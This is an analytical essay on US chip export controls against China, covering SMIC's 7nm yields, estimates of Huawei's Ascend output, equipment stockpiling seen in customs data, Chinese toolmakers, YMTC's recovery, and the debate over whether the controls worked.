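In May 2024, Rhodium Group wrote in *Thin Ice* that SMIC's 7nm phone chips had borne out its hypothesis from "last spring" that Chinese firms "could still push the limits of DUV lithography" to make phone processors and AI chips. The hypothesis appears just after a reference to "Running on Ice".

The published text of "Running on Ice" contains no such hypothesis. It never mentions DUV, and it mentions EUV once, to describe how TSMC made UNISOC's chip. In the closest passage, which suggests the opposite, Rhodium Group wrote that Chinese phone makers "cannot escape their heavy dependence on foreign foundries" for leading-edge chips.

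Rhodium may have raised the idea elsewhere that spring, perhaps with clients, since the note came from its corporate advisory business. It had also made its warning about advanced chips conditional on governments enforcing the controls rigorously. *All In* explains at length how SMIC could make 7nm chips with DUV machines, but it cites the Mate 60 Pro as evidence, so on the published record Rhodium recognised the possibility after Huawei had demonstrated it.

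### Why AI chips are harder than phone chips

The chips in AI data centres are much larger than phone processors. Rhodium Group compared two chips that TSMC made on 7nm processes without EUV: Apple's A13 phone processor, at 98 square millimetres, and Nvidia's A100, at 826. It assumed that about 600 A13 dies fit on a wafer, but only 66 A100 dies. If 20 defects each ruin a different die, 580 A13 dies still work, a yield of 97%, but only 46 A100 dies do, a yield of 70%.

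The example slightly overstates the loss because randomly scattered defects sometimes hit the same die twice. Allowing for this raises the expected A100 yield to about 74% and leaves the A13 yield at 97%.

Higher defect rates widen the gap in yield between small and large dies. Industry sources told CSIS in 2023 that about half of SMIC's 7nm dies worked, whereas TSMC had reached 76% in its early 7nm production. If random defects caused all of SMIC's losses, fewer than 1% of its dies would work at the size of an A100. The real figure would be higher, since defects tend to cluster and manufacturers can often switch off the faulty part of an AI chip and sell the rest. Designers can also split a chip into several smaller dies and join the good ones together. Rhodium Group noted that SMIC and Chinese packaging companies were working on this approach.

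The October 2023 rules made SMIC's yield more important. They put the AI-chip designers Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List under terms that threatened their access to TSMC, so these companies also had reason to look for a Chinese foundry.

### How many chips?

When the Mate 60 Pro came out, American officials and analysts doubted that SMIC could make the phone's processor in large numbers. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said on 19 September 2023 that there was "no evidence" of production at scale. CSIS warned that the yield might be as low as 15%.

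A rough calculation supports the higher yield estimate of 50%. One industry source told CSIS that SMIC could process 35,000 wafers a month at 14nm and 7nm combined, about a third of them at 7nm. CSIS assumed 550 Huawei phone dies per wafer, which gives about 77 million dies a year before losses. A 50% yield would leave about 38 million working chips, and a 15% yield fewer than 12 million. Huawei expected to sell roughly 20 million phones with the new chips in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with a 15% yield. The 60 million phones that analysts expected it to sell in 2024 would have required more wafers, a better yield or both.

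Estimates of Huawei's AI chips, sold under the name Ascend, vary partly because they count different things.

| Source and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | At most 200,000 | Ascend production capacity in 2025 |
| AEI, April 2026 | 800,000 | Reported Ascend shipments in 2025, mostly with TSMC-made silicon |
| AEI, April 2026 | 1.6 million | Huawei's target for logic dies in 2026 |

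The first figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that he gave it to a congressional committee. He gave it as an upper limit, "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He also warned Congress against a false sense of security.

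The 800,000 shipments don't necessarily contradict Kessler. AEI wrote that most of those chips came from a stock of TSMC-made wafers that Huawei had imported before US sanctions took effect. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) also cites an October 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei had used TSMC components in its top AI chips. As a hypothetical split, SMIC could have made the silicon for 200,000 of the Ascend chips and TSMC for the other 600,000. Both figures could then be right if Kessler left out chips made with the TSMC stock.

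The target for 2026 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing, because Huawei is running out of TSMC dies. It is also a smaller increase than it seems, because some accelerators, including Huawei's Ascend 910C, contain two logic dies. If all accelerators did, 1.6 million dies would make 800,000 of them, the same number reportedly shipped in 2025.

AEI thought China's machines could almost certainly print that many. Chinese companies probably bought about 90 suitable immersion machines in 2024 alone, and AEI estimated that these could support several million 7nm wafers. That estimate is an upper limit, because it assumes the machines run almost constantly and make no older chips. AEI was also arguing for tighter controls on such machines, so it had a reason to emphasise what they can do.

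Even so, SMIC would need far fewer wafers than that to meet the target, about 10,000 a month at 66 dies per wafer and a 20% yield. That is slightly less than its estimated 7nm capacity in 2023, though it would leave almost nothing for phone chips. CSIS's sources expected SMIC's combined 14nm and 7nm capacity to grow to 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024. Other factories may also contribute, since Ahmad and Wagner reported that SMIC was licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong on government orders.

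Yield is therefore probably a bigger obstacle than the number of lithography machines. If we simply assume that defects are random, a 20% yield on dies as large as the A100 corresponds to about 80% on phone dies, well above the 50% that CSIS heard about in 2023. SMIC could manage with a lower phone-die yield if Huawei's dies are smaller than the A100 or if partly defective ones can be sold. AEI cited estimates that SMIC's planned 5nm process would have yields as low as 20% and cost 40% to 50% more than TSMC's. Huawei may accept such costs because it can't buy from TSMC, but every wafer that SMIC spoils also uses machine time that could have gone to other chips.

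## Trade records and company accounts: stockpiled equipment, Chinese tools and YMTC

In early 2023, Chinese chipmakers seemed likely to run short of machines soon. Feng (2023) reports in *Weathering the Storm* that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, admitted that February that difficulty obtaining "bottleneck equipment" had stalled mass production at a new $7.6 billion plant in Beijing. SMIC had built the plant for 28nm chips, which the October 2022 controls were not supposed to affect.

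YMTC was in more trouble. Apple had certified its 128-layer memory for the iPhone but dropped the company as a supplier soon after the controls. YMTC reportedly planned to lay off up to 10% of its staff, and within four months it had cancelled up to 70% of its orders from Naura, a Chinese maker of etching, cleaning and deposition machines. It probably cancelled them because a production line needs every kind of machine, so a chipmaker that can't get the American ones has little use for the Chinese ones.

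Rhodium Group wrote in "Running on Ice" that YMTC had captured almost 5% of world NAND sales, by some estimates, before the controls and its addition to the Entity List in December 2022. State-backed investors then gave it $7 billion in rescue funding. Rhodium thought the money would do little to solve YMTC's real problem of finding non-US tools and software.

### Inferring a stockpile from import prices

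Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, a later note published in December 2024, examines stockpiling and uses Chinese customs data to identify the kinds of machines chipmakers were importing. The average price of an imported lithography system rose by more than 200% between early 2022 and early 2024, while ASML's average price for non-EUV machines rose by only about 20% worldwide. Rhodium concluded that Chinese buyers had mostly switched to more advanced machines.

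A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose an older machine costs $10 million and an advanced one costs $60 million. If advanced machines go from 10% to 55% of the machines bought, and all prices rise by 20%, the average price rises from $15 million to $45 million, an increase of 200%.

ASML could also have charged Chinese customers more because they were desperate. Rhodium answers that China bought roughly 90% of ASML's non-EUV systems in the first quarter of 2024, so a large Chinese premium would have raised the worldwide average price too. This is a good argument, but the average also depends on which models ASML sells, so it isn't a pure measure of inflation.

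It is harder to infer advanced chip production from imports of advanced machines, because chipmakers use immersion DUV machines for everything from 45nm to 7nm. A company that moved from 90nm to 28nm production would also raise the average import price. Rhodium's best evidence against this explanation is that the price increase was especially large in Shanghai, where SMIC has its 7nm lines, and in Guangdong, where Huawei was building a network of chip factories.

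Customs records don't show which production line a machine serves, or whether it has been unpacked. Some Chinese companies built nominally mature factories next to advanced ones and connected them with a "wafer bridge" so that wafers could pass between the two. Fuller (2023) reports in *Tech War or Phony War?* that SMIC's orders for its older plants included machines that could plausibly be used only at its advanced Shanghai plant. Outside vendors, some probably SMIC subsidiaries, ordered spare parts for the Shanghai plant.

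Import prices peaked in the second half of 2023 and levelled off in 2024, which Rhodium saw as a sign that the new American, Dutch and Japanese restrictions were at least partly working. But a stable high price only means that the mix of machines stopped changing, and Chinese companies were still buying a great deal. The news site Domino Theory reported in 2024 that China accounted for 49% of ASML's sales.

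CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives a more recent estimate for equipment of all kinds. It puts Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, which means foreign suppliers' share fell from about 75% to about 65%. Unless the whole market grew by more than 15%, foreign companies sold less equipment in China in 2025 than in 2024.

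Stockpiled machines also lose value if nobody can maintain them. ASML holds the tools and proprietary knowledge for servicing its lithography systems, which need regular calibration, software updates and new parts. In 2024, the Dutch government extended its export controls to parts and software for restricted machines. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, warned that if the company stopped servicing its machines in China, it would no longer know where they were or what their owners used them for.

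### The December 2024 rules and high-bandwidth memory

*Slaying Self-Reliance* was a response to a third round of US chip controls, which the Commerce Department issued on 2 December 2024. The department added 140 companies to the Entity List, including nearly every prominent Chinese toolmaker except AMEC. It set harsher rules for 16 organisations close to Huawei and SMIC, requiring foreign suppliers to get a US licence before selling them a wide range of tools. A single American chip in the factory that made a tool could be enough to bring that tool under US jurisdiction. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt, on the understanding that they would adopt equivalent controls.

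The rules also treated a wafer bridge as a warning sign that a supplier had to investigate before making a sale. Rhodium Group believed Washington was betting that Chinese yields would fall to critically low levels once foreign engineers stopped servicing the machines. That hadn't clearly happened by early 2026. SMIC had introduced its denser N+3 process in the meantime, though Paul Triolo reported in American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) that SMIC was still getting fewer than ten good Huawei AI chips from a wafer with room for about 60. Yields on such large chips were probably poor before the rules too, so it is hard to tell how much lost servicing contributed to the low yield.

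The December rules also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM chips and supplies data quickly to an AI processor. Huawei's Ascend 910B used Samsung's HBM2E, a version no Chinese company could make at the time. Huawei and other Chinese designers had reportedly been stockpiling HBM since early 2024, and the department gave suppliers another month before the ban took effect.

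Stockpiling works less well for memory than for machines, because a lithography system can print chips for years but each memory stack can go into only one processor. Huawei was still using its stockpile of Korean HBM2E in early 2026, according to American Affairs. Triolo expected the DRAM maker CXMT to produce mainly HBM2 and HBM2E that year, and a little of the newer HBM3. Nvidia was already using HBM3E in its Blackwell processors when the ban came in.

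### How good are Chinese tools?

Chinese toolmakers also grew quickly during the import boom. Rhodium Group found that combined sales at the five largest listed toolmakers had grown at an annualised rate of at least 30% in each of the previous nine quarters, or at least 80% in total. Naura's revenue had passed $1 billion in two of the previous four quarters. But Rhodium judged that even Naura and AMEC were significantly behind the best foreign companies in etching and deposition. Chinese makers of inspection equipment and of ion implanters, which change the electrical properties of silicon, were at a very early stage.

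Fuller had purchasing data from an unnamed investment bank. The table uses them to show how much Chinese suppliers' share of purchases varied from company to company.

| Buyer | Main products | Period | Etching tools | Deposition tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YMTC | NAND memory | 2021 | 21% | 10% |
| Hua Hong | Mostly mature-node chips | January to October 2022 | 38% | 14% |
| GTA | Power and analog chips | January to October 2022 | 87% | 53% |

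GTA could already equip much of a factory with Chinese machines, but its chips were among the least demanding to make. Inspection tools were much harder to replace because a bad one can ruin a whole plant's yield, which makes buyers wary of newcomers. The market leader, the US company KLA, also improves its machines with data from the advanced factories that use them, and Chinese companies have little access to such factories.

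Reuters reported in October 2023 that Chinese toolmakers had won almost half of the orders in the first eight months of that year. Fuller found that the underlying report counted machines regardless of price, so a cleaning machine counted as much as a lithography system that cost many times more. The report also left out most advanced factories.

CSIS's estimate for 2025 was 35%, compared with 10% to 15% before the controls and an official target of 30%. Chinese companies supplied 40% of the market in etching and thin-film deposition. CSIS thought most of these gains were probably in tools for mature nodes. For instance, Naura reportedly supplied 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces for SMIC's 28nm production.

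Triolo's industry sources told him that in late 2025 Chinese officials started asking chipmakers to use at least 50% Chinese tools when they add capacity. The guidance is unofficial and probably unwritten. Officials typically reject proposals below 50%, but they make exceptions where Chinese tools are scarce, especially for advanced nodes. It is unclear whether the 50% refers to the number of machines or their cost, which makes a big difference because lithography machines are so expensive.

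Lithography remains the largest gap. The Shanghai company SMEE had planned to finish a 28nm immersion machine in late 2022, but the first one reached SMIC only in the summer of 2025, according to American Affairs. By early 2026 SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a company half owned by the Huawei-linked toolmaker SiCarrier. Triolo thought that Chinese immersion machines might enter mass production in the second half of 2027 if they proved reliable enough. SMIC did not need them for the most critical layers of its 7nm chips because it had already bought enough machines from ASML, and this stockpile has probably made Chinese lithography less urgent for the company.

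A Chinese EUV machine is further away. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but not yet make working chips. Triolo's contacts had seen no independent proof of the light source. Reuters suggested a production machine would not be ready before 2030. Triolo thought it could come sooner, though China would also need very precise mirrors, nearly flawless masks to carry the circuit patterns, and the specialised machines that write the masks.

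### YMTC's return

In October 2023, TechInsights reported that it had found a 232-layer YMTC chip, far above the 128-layer threshold in the US rules, in a consumer solid-state drive. This suggested that the company was not finished, but it was weak evidence that YMTC could expand or replace its equipment. YMTC had developed the chip before the controls and could have made it on machines it already owned.

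Fuller was still pessimistic a month later. He noted that the Commerce Department was much stricter with YMTC than with SMIC or CXMT, and expected China's progress in NAND to stall if the restrictions stayed in place.

Both forecasts have since proved wrong. According to Counterpoint Research figures in 권 (2026), *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, YMTC's share of world NAND revenue rose from 9% in the first quarter of 2025 to 14% a year later. That is nearly three times the share Rhodium gave for the period before the controls. In the second quarter of 2026, YMTC ranked third in the world by shipments with 16.5%, behind Samsung and SK Hynix. An earlier Counterpoint estimate, reported in 황 (2026), *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*, put its share for that quarter at 14%, which also ranked third. It was only fifth by revenue because it sold relatively few of the expensive drives that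 companies buy for data centres.

A worldwide memory boom is the main reason the company's accounts look even better. YMTC's parent company had revenue of 47.0 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, about three times its quarterly average for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from YMTC's average NAND price, which was 173% above its 2025 average. The volume of memory it sold probably grew by around 10%. Market share is a better test of the 2023 verdict than revenue, since higher prices also raised competitors' revenue.

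The boom may also have reduced YMTC's need to raise money. Its parent company applied in August 2026 to raise 33 billion yuan on the Shanghai stock exchange, including 20.8 billion to upgrade YMTC's production lines. It put the share sale on hold after Chinese share prices fell sharply in October, according to *中 최대 낸드 업체 YMTC, 6.8조원 상장 계획 보류* (박, 2026). The delay may not matter much, as the parent had earned 33.4 billion yuan in the first quarter alone. YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027, according to *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026).

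YMTC managed this partly through its own design, called Xtacking. YMTC makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then bonds the two. This has helped it add layers with its existing equipment. NAND also depends less on lithography than logic does, so YMTC could do without the kind of machine that Chinese companies were least able to make.

YMTC also found replacements for American tools, which Rhodium had considered very difficult. AMEC and Naura supplied 16% of its etching tools in 2021, but American Affairs reported in February 2026 that they had replaced its American suppliers of those tools. Triolo wrote that YMTC had a fully domestic production line for advanced NAND and that its third factory would reportedly use only Chinese tools. This looks too optimistic, at least for the company as a whole. *China's YMTC targets 70% domestic chipmaking tools* (Li,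 2026) reported that in November 2026 YMTC was aiming for 70% Chinese tools and still depended on foreign ones for advanced NAND.

Rhodium's verdict described YMTC reasonably well in March 2023, when the company was cancelling orders and planning layoffs. But it predicted the next three years poorly, mainly because Rhodium underestimated how fast Chinese toolmakers would improve once YMTC had little choice but to work with them.

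### Did the controls slow China down or speed it up?

Fuller, Triolo and CSIS all accept that China's chip industry did better than Washington had hoped. They disagree about why, and therefore about what the United States should do next.

Fuller blamed weak enforcement. A source close to American toolmakers told him that officials were approving licences with little regard for their own technical standards, and he called SMIC's chip for the Mate 60 Pro "a direct result of loose licensing". Sales figures partly fit this account, since Applied Materials and Lam Research sold less to China just after the controls and then far more in the third quarter of 2023. But much of that equipment could have gone to factories making older types of chip, which needed no special permission. SMIC had also made a 7nm mining chip by July 2022, so later licences may well explain how it produced enough chips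 for Huawei's phones, but not how it learned to make 7nm chips. Fuller would need licence records and installation dates for the machines in SMIC's Shanghai plant to establish that the licences made this volume possible.

Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic tools because foreign ones were better, and decades of industrial policy had failed to change that. Triolo and CSIS argue that the controls succeeded by giving chipmakers a reason to put up with worse machines while the suppliers learned. YMTC is the best example. An industry insider described the process to Triolo as the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

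But China was already moving in this direction before the October 2022 controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) notes that Beijing set out in 2014 to lead the world in every part of the chip supply chain by 2030. In August 2020 it promised tax breaks to toolmakers. Fuller's data show that Chinese companies' share of deposition tools bought by domestic foundries rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022, almost entirely before the controls. Earlier US sanctions on Huawei may have contributed to the rise, but they were separate from the October controls.

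Triolo and CSIS would therefore have to show that Chinese tools gained ground faster after October 2022 than they would have without the controls. They could compare chipmakers that lost access to American tools with similar ones that did not. If Chinese suppliers gained just as much at mature factories, which could still buy American machines, then subsidies and lower prices might explain most of the change. The test is imperfect because an unrestricted company may also buy Chinese tools for fear of being restricted next. Still, CSIS itself attributes most of the gains to mature nodes, which is a problem for the argument.

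Other critics want tighter controls. Some of those cited by the Congressional Research Service complain that the Commerce Department has been slow to list Chinese companies and close loopholes. Until December 2024, AMEC kept a special status that made it easier to buy American goods. New rules also take so long to prepare that Chinese companies have warning and time to stockpile. These critics have a strong case on lithography, where Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy machines that they still can't replace. YMTC is harder for them to explain, because it recovered despite facing some of the strictest American controls. They could reply that the controls on memory were largely American, and that Rhodium had expected Japan and European governments to reject the security argument for them. But then their proposals depend on allied governments agreeing to much more than they did in 2023.

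Triolo draws the opposite conclusion, that Washington can now hold back Chinese toolmakers only by relaxing its controls on equipment. This would work only if Chinese chipmakers went back to American suppliers in large numbers. Fuller also thought in 2023 that chipmakers might lose interest in domestic tools if licences were easy to get. That seems less likely now that Chinese officials reject many plans for new factories with less than 50% domestic equipment.
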